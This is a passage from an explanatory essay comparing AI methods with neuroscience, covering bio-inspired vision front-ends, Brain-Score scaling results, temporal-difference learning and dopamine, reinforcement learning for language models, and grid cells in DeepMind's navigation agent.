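| ResNet50 with the VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneBlock protected against attack nearly as well as the special training did, while reducing accuracy on clean images much less. On images with ordinary corruption, it scored only 1.2 points higher than the plain network.

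It is less clear that the protection came from resembling V1. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on attacked images by 30.6 points but slightly raised it on clean and corrupted ones. The version without noise predicted V1 neurons about as well as the full model, so predicting V1 well can't explain why the full model was so much more robust. Dapello and colleagues also found no significant loss when they drew the filters evenly from the biological range instead of using the measured distributions. The V1 filters did matter in some form, since adding noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full improvement.

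The VOneBlock copies the visual cortex much more literally than the convolutional network does. It has a narrow interface, taking in an image and producing a fixed set of feature maps, and it improved resistance to adversarial attacks in three different networks, though the rest of each network had to learn how to use it. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the approach to the stages before the cortex. But the VOneBlock makes networks less accurate on clean images, which are most of what they have to handle, and it has not become a standard part of vision systems.

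### Reading CAPTCHAs from a few examples

The recursive cortical network, which Dileep George (now at Astera) and his colleagues at Vicarious published in *Science* in 2017, borrows more from the visual cortex than the layout of V1. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, as the visual cortex partly seems to. Sideways connections between neighbouring pieces of outline keep it continuous. Signals run both up and down the network's layers. If the upper layers identify part of an image as a possible B, the network works back down to find which edges a B would account for, and tries to match the remaining edges to other letters. This helps with CAPTCHAs, where the letters often touch or overlap.

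The network solved about two-thirds of the puzzles from the widely used reCAPTCHA service after training on a handful of clean examples of each character. For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network on 2.3 million images of one style of CAPTCHA. It solved about 90% of CAPTCHAs in that style, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the letters were spaced 15% farther apart, a change that hardly affects people.

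This is the best evidence from vision for Hassabis's 2010 plan, because a design based on several findings about the cortex learned from far less data than the engineers' standard method needed. However, much of that efficiency came from assumptions that suit letters, which people recognise almost entirely by their outlines. Photographs of fur, grass or crowds are harder to describe by outline, and the design never became competitive on large collections of photographs. Engineers saved data another way, by training a network once on a very large general collection and then adapting it to a new task with few examples. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, and its staff split between a robotics subsidiary and DeepMind.

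### Do better vision systems resemble the brain more?

Many of the strongest vision systems are now vision transformers, which drop most of the structure that came from Hubel and Wiesel. A typical one cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 square patches and uses attention to link any patch to any other from the first layer on, instead of using small receptive fields that grow from layer to layer. It does keep weight sharing, applying the same weights to every patch, even though this contradicts the biology.

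Neuroscientists can still compare these systems with the brain, and Gershman hoped that engineers could use such comparisons as an extra test of their algorithms. The best-known test, Brain-Score, combines many comparisons with the brains and behaviour of people and monkeys. For the comparisons with neurons, researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. They fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activity, then check the predictions on images left out of the fitting.

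For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted neurons' responses better. Linsley and colleagues report that this stopped at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in IT neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks have tended to predict these neurons less well. The network at the turning point had a VOneBlock and internal loops. On a different set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of pictures that mattered for recognition. The most accurate networks relied on other parts, including backgrounds and watermarks.

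Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that the match levels off. With C as the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, their fitted curves are

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

Increasing computation a hundredfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, raises the match to neurons from 0.39 to 0.44 and the match to behaviour from 0.30 to 0.47. So networks can come closer to people's choices, including their mistakes, without their units becoming much more like neurons. Convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well even before training, while transformers needed a lot of data to catch up. With enough data, the designs ended up about equal, so the local wiring of convolutional networks helps most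 when data are scarce.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, and compared them with human brain scans. The larger versions matched the scans better, especially in brain areas far from V1. But the average correlation rose only from 0.096 to 0.107 while the network grew about fiftyfold, which is hard to distinguish from levelling off.

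Learning without labels may explain part of the disagreement with Linsley and colleagues, who adjusted all their networks to classify ImageNet pictures. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* (2026), a comparison with human brainwaves, suggests that the later layers of convolutional networks lose information that predicts the brain's response, as they reduce each image to a fixed list of categories. In that study, transformers matched the later part of the brain's response more closely.

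Even a high score may not mean much. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Very different designs tied for the best match in most visual areas. On the weighted-sum test, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brains did, or better, so the test could no longer separate them. The study also measured how closely each area's activity resembles that of every other area. This pattern was nearly the same from person to person, but many of the top networks did not reproduce it. A network can therefore predict several areas one at a time without capturing how they work together.

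These results weaken the case for using the brain to check AI vision models. Models that are more like the visual cortex no longer tend to be better at recognising objects. Gershman thought the brain would help most in telling algorithms apart, but this is hard to do with the tests.

### Feedback and the limits of the component

Most of these networks pass signals only forward, while in the visual cortex most connections between areas run in both directions. Linsley and colleagues note that feedback and loops are key to primate vision but hard to run efficiently on the chips that train large networks. In 2019 Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed monkeys pictures of objects that the monkeys recognized easily but forward-only networks did not. The information needed to identify the object appeared in IT about 30 milliseconds later than for other pictures, which suggests that the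 brain was using loops to identify it.

Loops inside the visual system don't stop vision from being a separate component. Suppose a unit's activity h depends on its input x and on its own previous activity:

new h = f(x + w·h)

Running this rule three times gives the same result as building three layers that each apply it once with the same weight w. A deep enough forward network can therefore compute the same result as a loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks with loops matched the brain better than forward networks when trained on few images, and that the advantage shrank as the number of images grew. This is consistent with larger forward networks learning something equivalent to a loop, but it doesn't prove that they do.

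The feedback loops between visual areas make it harder to treat each area as a component. A copy of V4 alone would lack the signals that V4 normally gets back from IT, and the results of Höfling and colleagues suggest that a good model also has to capture relations between areas. The same applies to smaller parts, such as the patches of IT that respond mostly to faces. The visual system as a whole is a better candidate for a component because these loops stay inside it.

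The visual cortex also receives signals from other parts of the brain. Its neurons respond more strongly to something the animal is attending to, and people's expectations can change what they see in an unclear picture. These signals seem to matter little for naming an object at a glance, since forward-only networks do as well as people on ImageNet. But when someone searches a messy desk for keys, their goal affects both what the visual system picks out and where the eyes go next. An engineer could supply that goal as an input if it amounts to a short description of the target and its likely place. This would be harder if the goal includes most of what the searcher knows about desks, keys and the person who last used them.

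## Reinforcement learning and the dopamine system

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number, such as the points scored in a game. Engineers had a working algorithm for this about ten years before neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain.

Reward often comes long after the actions that determine it, as when a chess player loses because of a mistake thirty moves earlier. Many reinforcement learning systems deal with this by estimating the value of each state. A state is a description of the situation, such as the positions of the pieces, and its value is the total reward the system can expect from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

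If the estimated values were right, the value of a state s would equal, on average, the next reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far one step of experience departs from this:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The system then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

new V(s) = V(s) + α·δ

A temporal-difference algorithm can learn at every step of a game from the change in its predictions, without waiting for the game to end.

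Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let the discount factor γ = 1 and the learning rate α = 0.5. The animal can't tell when the light will come, so we treat the value of waiting for it as 0. The light's value also starts at 0. The error at the light equals the light's value, and the error at the juice is 1 minus the light's value.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
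|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

Over the first three trials, the prediction error shrinks when the juice arrives and grows when the light comes on. On the fourth trial the juice doesn't come, so the error is negative at the time the juice was due, and the light's value falls to about 0.44.

### What dopamine neurons do

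Dopamine is a neuromodulator released by a small population of midbrain neurons whose axons reach much of the brain. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz spent years recording from these neurons in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared those recordings with TD errors.

Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a monkey received juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for a lever as soon as a light came on, and the neurons fired their burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have arrived. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no external cue to mark the time.

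The pattern matches the table, with a burst at the juice on the first trial, a burst at the light later on, and a dip when the juice doesn't come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts. Schultz had made many of the recordings before anyone compared them with TD errors, so much of the match was found after the fact. But the theory also made new predictions. For example, if one light always leads to a second light and then to juice, the burst should move to the first light.

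Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. In the 1960s Leon Kamin had shown that a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns almost nothing about a sound added to the light, an effect called blocking. The TD error explains this because the light already predicts the food, so the error is zero and the rat learns nothing new. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when the reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

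### Where the algorithm came from

The work began with psychologists who studied animal behaviour. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at signals that preceded food, and Edward Thorndike's cats learned to escape from puzzle boxes by repeating whatever had worked. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a formula in which learning is proportional to the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted one. Their formula could not represent time within a trial. Sutton and Andrew Barto, computer scientists who also read psychology, published a related model in 1981, and Sutton set out TD learning in full in 1988, nine years before the dopamine finding.

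Gershman thinks this history shows only a weak influence from biology. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, he compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm. If the data had been a strong inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto could have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they spent the years between working out the structure of the learning problem, and the solution then gave them a better model of animal learning.

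Schultz and colleagues credit biology with more, writing that data on how animals learn predictions "originally inspired" the algorithm. Dudhabhate and Costa call the discoveries of learning theorists the foundation for artificial learning algorithms. Gershman's comparison doesn't rule this out, because experiments can show researchers which problem to solve years before anyone solves it. The TD error is very close to Rescorla and Wagner's formula with the term γV(s′) added. That term lets a cue that predicts reward act as a reward itself. Pavlov had already seen this in dogs, which learned to respond to a new cue paired only with an old one.

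Engineers, however, already had most of the ideas behind temporal-difference (TD) learning. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published an error-correcting rule for electronic circuits with essentially the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position to match its evaluation of later positions. So someone would probably have developed TD learning without research on animal learning, though perhaps later.

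Reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' observations of animal behavior, not on the kind of brain recordings that Hassabis's 2010 plan relied on. The dopamine recordings came later and fit his argument about validation instead.

### Experience replay

In 1992, Lin tested experience replay on simulated creatures that looked for food while avoiding enemies. He thought it wasteful to use an experience only once, especially if it was rare or hard to obtain. His programs replayed each run from the last step to the first. Suppose a creature passes through five states on the way to food, with all values at 0 and α = 1. Replaying the run forwards teaches it only that the fifth state is good, while replaying backwards carries the value to all five in one pass.

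Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the rat hippocampus that had been active together during a task were active together again in sleep. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats pausing after a run replay it backwards. Lin had published a closely matching procedure, including the backward order, 14 years earlier.

DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper described experience replay as biologically inspired. DQN learned by reducing a form of the TD error on random batches of 32 experiences drawn from its most recent million frames of play. Using the same design for 49 Atari games, it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. DeepMind also tested DQN without replay on five games, and the score fell from 317 to 10 in Breakout and from 1,089 to 373 in Space Invaders.

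Knowledge of the hippocampus might still have helped with the details of replay. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind improved replay by choosing experiences with large TD errors more often, which beat random sampling on 41 of 49 games. They noted that rats also seem to replay some experiences more than others, particularly those linked to reward. But engineers had already developed a similar method in 1993, called prioritized sweeping, which directs computation to the states whose values have changed most.

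### Predicting a range of rewards

Ordinary TD learning estimates only the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built a system that estimated a probability for each of 51 possible amounts of future reward, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. Across 57 Atari games, with random play scored as 0% and a human player as 100%, its median score was 178% and its mean was 701%, compared with 79% and 228% for DQN.

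A later version of the idea needs only a small change to the TD rule. Many predictors learn side by side, and each one uses different learning rates for positive and negative errors. Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor stops changing, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance, which happens at

V = 10·α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

where α₊ is its learning rate for good surprises and α₋ its learning rate for bad ones. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the predictor settles at 7.5. With the rates swapped, it settles at 2.5, and with equal rates at 5. Together, the predictors carry information about the spread of rewards as well as the average.

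If dopamine neurons work like this, they should respond differently to the same reward. A reward of 5 would cause a dip in firing in the neuron that predicts 7.5 and a burst in the one that predicts 2.5. Under the standard theory, all the neurons would switch from dips to bursts at the same reward size.

Dabney and colleagues tested this in 2020 using existing recordings from mice in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The mice received water in seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which was coming. Each neuron switched from dips to bursts at a consistent amount, which differed between neurons. Neurons that switched at larger amounts also responded relatively more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. The team then used the neurons' responses to reconstruct a distribution similar to that of the actual rewards.

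This is better evidence of convergence than the global workspace in language models, because the engineers' algorithm predicted a specific pattern that neuroscientists had mostly missed by averaging across neurons. The neurons could differ for other reasons, such as receiving different inputs, but a separate experiment makes it less likely that such reasons fully explain the differences. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues reported that cells in the mouse striatum, a main target of dopamine, carry information about the variance of reward. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine input, this information became disorganised, while the information about average reward survived.

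### Learning backwards from rewards

If dopamine doesn't signal TD errors at all, the best-known case of convergence is doubtful. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals mostly learn backwards, by waiting for a reward and then searching memory for what came before it. This is easier than predicting what will follow every cue, because rewards are rarer than cues.

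Suppose that a tone sounds ten times, a drop of sugar follows each tone, and ten more drops arrive without a tone. A tone then precedes only 50% of the drops. The animal can calculate how often sugar follows a tone by multiplying this figure by the number of drops per tone: 0.5 × 20/10 = 1, or 100%. In the model of Jeong and colleagues, an animal checks whether a cue precedes reward more often than expected by chance, and dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

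They ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, the part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors was strongest. In one test, mice new to the experiment received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse.

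In another test, Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. In a TD model with γ = 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall from about 0.73 to 0.39. The mice quickly adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly. Jeong and colleagues also suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. According to their TD simulations, this should have prevented learning, but every mouse learned.

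The results are hard to explain with the usual TD models, but Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version. A TD model needs a description of the animal's states, and theorists can choose that description almost freely.

Uchida, Gershman and others used that freedom in their reply. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that a cue predicted a reward and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. Backward learning should weaken responses to the original cue in both cases, because that cue precedes only some of the rewards.

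A TD model can explain the difference if it has suitable states for the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the cue is a smaller improvement. If the cue is worth 0.9 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.3, the error at the cue drops from 0.9 to 0.6. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents the result as support for the idea that the brain calculates TD errors from the animal's beliefs about which state it is in.

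Defenders of backward learning have an answer to this too. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, mice may treat two cues that precede the same reward as partly the same cue. Every cued reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association.

A newer result from the laboratory behind the 2022 study is harder to explain by redescribing the states. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone paired with sugar about every 60 seconds in one group and about every 600 seconds in another. The first group needed 94 trials to learn and the second only 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half. Giving sugar after only half of the tones doubled the time between rewards, and mice then learned in about half as many rewarded trials.

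The backward model predicts this scaling, but the standard TD models that Burke and colleagues tried did not reproduce it. Adjusting the TD learning rate to the time between rewards gave a closer fit, but the adjusted model still took longer to learn when trials were far apart. The dip at a missing reward also appeared after about 107 unrewarded trials, long after the response to the tone, which appeared after about 25. In the simple table above, the two develop together. Other laboratories still need to repeat these experiments, which are currently the best reason to doubt that the standard TD model describes how mice learn.

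TD learning works in machines whatever dopamine does, so engineers can use it without settling this dispute. Evidence for backward learning in the brain would weaken the claim of convergence, but it would also give engineers a new algorithm to try, which is closer to what Hassabis hoped for in 2010. So far, supporters of backward learning have tested it mainly on simulated conditioning tasks, not on the kinds of problem where TD learning has succeeded.

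### Dopamine signals that are not reward errors

Many defenders of the TD account no longer hold its original form. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call it "probably too simple". Dopamine neurons that send axons to different regions have different patterns of activity, many of which don't look like reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa list experiments in which dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, such as one with a different flavour. The error in these cases is about which reward will arrive, not its value.

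Some of the clearest evidence comes from rats. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes experiments that activated the animals' dopamine neurons while they learned which events followed which. The rats linked the earlier cues to the events that came next, even when those events were worth nothing. The cues did not become attractive in themselves, which they should have if dopamine simply added value. Costa's own recordings, published in 2025, also point to errors about features other than value.

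Some dopamine signals resemble reward prediction errors that use only part of the animal's prediction. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, matches the reward minus the reward predicted from the current stimulus alone, ignoring what the animal expects for other reasons. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that short bursts of dopamine help drive the animal's learned response to a cue, in addition to their role in learning.

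These findings make it unlikely that dopamine carries a single number with the same meaning throughout the brain. They are weaker evidence against the idea that some dopamine neurons compute TD errors, and a claim of convergence requires only that some do.

### A small rule that needs large inputs

The TD rule is very easy to separate from the system that uses it. It takes in a reward and two estimates of value, puts out one number, and fits in a few lines of code. The brain's version may also be compact. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Uchida's team reported in an October 2025 preprint that two types of neuron are central to it in mice. Cells in the striatum send signals to dopamine neurons, which use them to calculate the error. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes reward errors in cells outside the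 dopamine system too, but an engineer can copy the rule without knowing where all of them are.

Most of the difficulty in using the rule is in its input, a state description that separates situations with different expected rewards. The dopamine neurons don't supply this description. In their model of the juice experiments, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain keeps a separate signal for each moment after the light, each with its own weight. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain does this.

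Their own data show that the model's predictions depend on that assumption. When the juice came half a second early, the neurons fired a burst and did not dip at the usual time. A model that only counts the time since the light would still predict juice at the usual time, so it would wrongly predict a dip. To avoid this error, the model has to treat the early juice as ending the wait, which is a fact about the task that the TD rule can't provide.

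More complicated tasks need richer states. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, trained rats on a task in which the timing and flavour of several rewards changed. A model that treated the task as a single sequence of moments could not explain the dopamine signals, which seemed to draw on several predictions at once. An animal that can't be sure what state it is in also needs to weigh the possibilities. Gershman and Uchida (2019), in *Believing in Dopamine*, argue that several kinds of uncertainty affect the calculation of prediction errors.

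The reward signal also comes from elsewhere, and in Byrnes's account the innate circuits supply it. Juice is worth less to an animal that has just drunk its fill, so something has to track the body's needs. A single number is also a limited teaching signal. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided only by a general "better than expected" signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

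DQN shows how engineers supply the reward and state description that the temporal-difference (TD) rule needs. The game's score was the reward, and a convolutional network turned the last four frames into a state description. The network learned this description by reducing the TD error, so the rule shaped one of its own inputs. The brain may do something similar, but the rule is only a few lines long and isn't most of what makes an animal good at learning from reward. For AGI, the harder problem is learning what the states of the world are.

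### How language models learn from reward

Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word of text, which doesn't involve reward. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful and better at reasoning. The leading companies publish few details about their training, so most of what outsiders know comes from older papers and from developers who release their models.

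OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, made one approach standard. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict which answer they would prefer. That network's score became the reward, and a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to earn more of it. PPO also trains a "critic" to estimate how well an answer will turn out while the model is still writing it. For each word, it combines the TD errors that follow:

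advantage = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. A positive advantage makes the word more likely in future. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after a word, then with γ = 1 and no reward yet, δ is 0.2. It is an error of the same kind as the one at the light in the juice example.

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the critic in its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and other developers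 have since adopted variants of it. The group's average serves as a prediction of the reward, but GRPO makes no predictions at intermediate steps and computes no TD error.

Both methods descend from an algorithm that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly toward higher reward. Neither came from neuroscience. Subtracting an average from the reward is a statistical technique for making learning less noisy, but PPO's critic descends from Barto and Sutton's work and, more distantly, from the psychology of Thorndike, Rescorla and Wagner. Experience replay plays little part in either method because both normally train on answers the current model has just written.

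## Grid cells and the coding of space

A system that learns from reward has to know what state it is in, and for a rat looking for food, much of that state is its position. Rats can track their position partly by path integration, which means adding up their own movements. Hassabis named grid cells in 2012 as a brain structure that might inspire new algorithms. They are a good test of his plan because neuroscientists understand them unusually well and DeepMind later tried to use them.

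### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, which are cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular spot. In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Norway reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize in 2014.

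Grid cells come in groups called grid modules. The cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation, and their patterns are shifted copies of one another. A rat has only a handful of modules. Early measurements suggested that the spacing grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 from one module to the next. But Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who review 20 years of theory in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, think it is unclear whether a constant ratio fits the data.

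### A code made of remainders

The activity of a single grid cell isn't enough to determine where the rat is, because the cell fires in many places. The combined activity of several grid modules is enough, and the arithmetic is easiest to see in one dimension.

If each place cell fires at one position, a corridor with 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, requires 60 place cells. Three grid modules with periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions can code the same corridor with only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells. The active cell in each module gives the remainder when the position is divided by that module's period, so position 37 has the code (1, 1, 2).

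| Position | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 39 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All 60 positions have different labels because no two periods share a factor greater than 1. Periods of 4 and 6 would give 24 combinations, but the labels would repeat after 12 positions. Adding a grid module with a period of 7 raises the total to 19 cells and 420 positions.

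One step forward advances every grid module by one, from (1, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 3), and each module updates independently of the others. The code also makes it easy to find the way to a goal. If the rat is at 37 and the food is at 52, or (1, 0, 2), subtracting the rat's label from the food's gives (0, 3, 0), counting −1 as 3 in the module with period 4. The only number from 0 to 59 with those remainders is 15, the distance to the food.

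Small errors in this code can have large effects. If the last grid module slips by one, (1, 1, 2) becomes (1, 1, 3), the label for position 13. To reject that reading, a rat would need extra information, such as seeing that it is near the far end of the corridor.

Twelve cells that are each either on or off have 4,096 possible patterns, so grid modules are far from the most compact code. Dorrell and Whittington explain that the brain might use them anyway because they make it simple to update a position after a movement. To represent a step east, each of the 12 cells only has to pass its activity to the next cell in its module, whereas an arbitrary labelling would need a separate rule for each position. They also searched by computer for the best code for a limited number of neurons. When the code only had to identify positions, the search produced cells with scattered firing spots. It produced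 several grid modules when the code also had to support path integration and a decoder could read combinations of cells. When there were more neurons than positions, plain place cells were always the best code.

### A circuit that adds up movement

The leading theory of how grid cells update their activity is the continuous attractor network. A simple model of the grid module with period 5 is a ring of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Nearby cells support one another's activity and inhibit cells farther away, so the activity gathers into one bump. The bump stays in place when the rat stands still, so the ring stores the rat's position.

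The circuit needs more cells to move the bump. Each cell on the ring excites two partners, one that fires only if the rat is also moving east and one that fires only if it is also moving west. Each partner excites the ring cell one place over in its own direction. If the bump is at cell 2 and the rat runs east, cell 2's eastward partner fires and excites cell 3, while the westward partner stays quiet. The bump moves to cell 3. When the rat runs faster, the partners fire more and the bump moves faster. After cell 4 the bump returns to cell 0, so each cell fires again every five steps. To track position on a floor, the ring becomes a sheet of cells whose opposite edges join, forming a doughnut shape.

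Theorists proposed this kind of circuit for the sense of direction in the 1990s, and experimenters have since confirmed it in fruit flies. The evidence in mammals is less direct but strong. The entorhinal cortex contains cells that fire in a grid pattern only when the animal faces a certain way, as the partner cells should. Researchers have also estimated the connections between the two kinds of cell from the timing of their spikes, and Dorrell and Whittington report that the estimates match the shifted pattern.

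Experiments have also confirmed several of the theory's predictions (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022, *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*). If the wiring produces the bump, two cells that fire together in one room should also fire together in another room and in sleep, and they do. Recordings from many grid cells at once also show activity that follows the surface of a doughnut, as the theory predicts.

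Disrupting grid cells makes animals worse at path integration. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex does so, but it also affects many other cells. In a more precise experiment, removing one type of receptor from this region in mice disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position, and the mice did worse at tasks that depend on path integration. Mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease also have disrupted grid cells and poor path integration, though the disease has many other effects.

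As a possible component, the circuit has a narrow interface, taking in speed and direction and giving out a label for position. It also needs occasional corrections, because errors add up. If each step adds an independent error of 1 cm, the typical error after 10,000 steps is about a metre. The corrections seem to come from landmarks, which another part of the system has to recognise.

### DeepMind's navigating agent

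DeepMind trained a recurrent network to path-integrate, rather than copying this circuit, and then examined what the network had learned (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*). The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. It had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. A layer of 512 units connected the recurrent part to the output, and the team used dropout, silencing half of these units at random at each step.

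After 15 seconds of running, the trained network's error averaged 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. In the middle layer, 129 of the 512 units had a grid-like pattern. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before. The team trained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time. None appeared when the network was trained without dropout or a similar constraint.

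Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find goals in virtual mazes. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the activity of the middle layer. Afterwards it received both the stored activity and the current activity, so it could learn to compare them, much like subtracting one label from another in the corridor. Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points, and Banino and colleagues give these average scores for 90-second episodes:

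| Navigator | Maze without doors | Maze with changing doors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the grid network | 346.5 | 284.3 |
| Professional game player | 261 | 240.5 |
| Agent given place-cell activity | 258.8 | 90.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning agent | 137.0 | 48.7 |

The comparison with the human means little, since the player had only ten practice episodes in each maze. The place-cell agent is a better benchmark because it received its true position, while the grid agent had to estimate its own. In a test maze where new doors opened, the grid agent headed for those on the direct route to the goal and scored 124.1, about twice the other agents' scores. In another maze, it took a corridor that had been closed throughout training, while the other agents kept to the longer route they knew.

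It is less clear how much the grid-like units contributed. When Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the stored goal activity, the agent scored 126.1, only 17% below the 152.5 it scored after they silenced a random quarter. They suggest that the agent had learned to cope with the incomplete code during training. The other units may also have carried much of the same information.

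DeepMind's own account of the work, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), describes the grid-like units as a "striking convergence" with the brain and the work as support for taking inspiration from brain algorithms. Both descriptions are partly right. The grid-like units are convergent because training produced them. But the place cells in the training target came from neuroscience, and so did the idea of comparing the code for the goal with the code for the current location.

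Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, published a similar result at about the same time with a much smaller network. They trained 100 units to report the network's x and y coordinates while keeping its activity and weights low. Some units developed regular patterns, while others responded to walls or formed parallel bands. Those that responded to walls appeared first, as in young rats. The regular patterns followed the shape of the arena, with rectangular grids in a square arena and nearly triangular ones in a triangular arena, whereas real grid cells keep their triangular pattern in square boxes. Cueva and Wei thought this might not hold for rats raised entirely in a square box.

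### The dispute over trained networks

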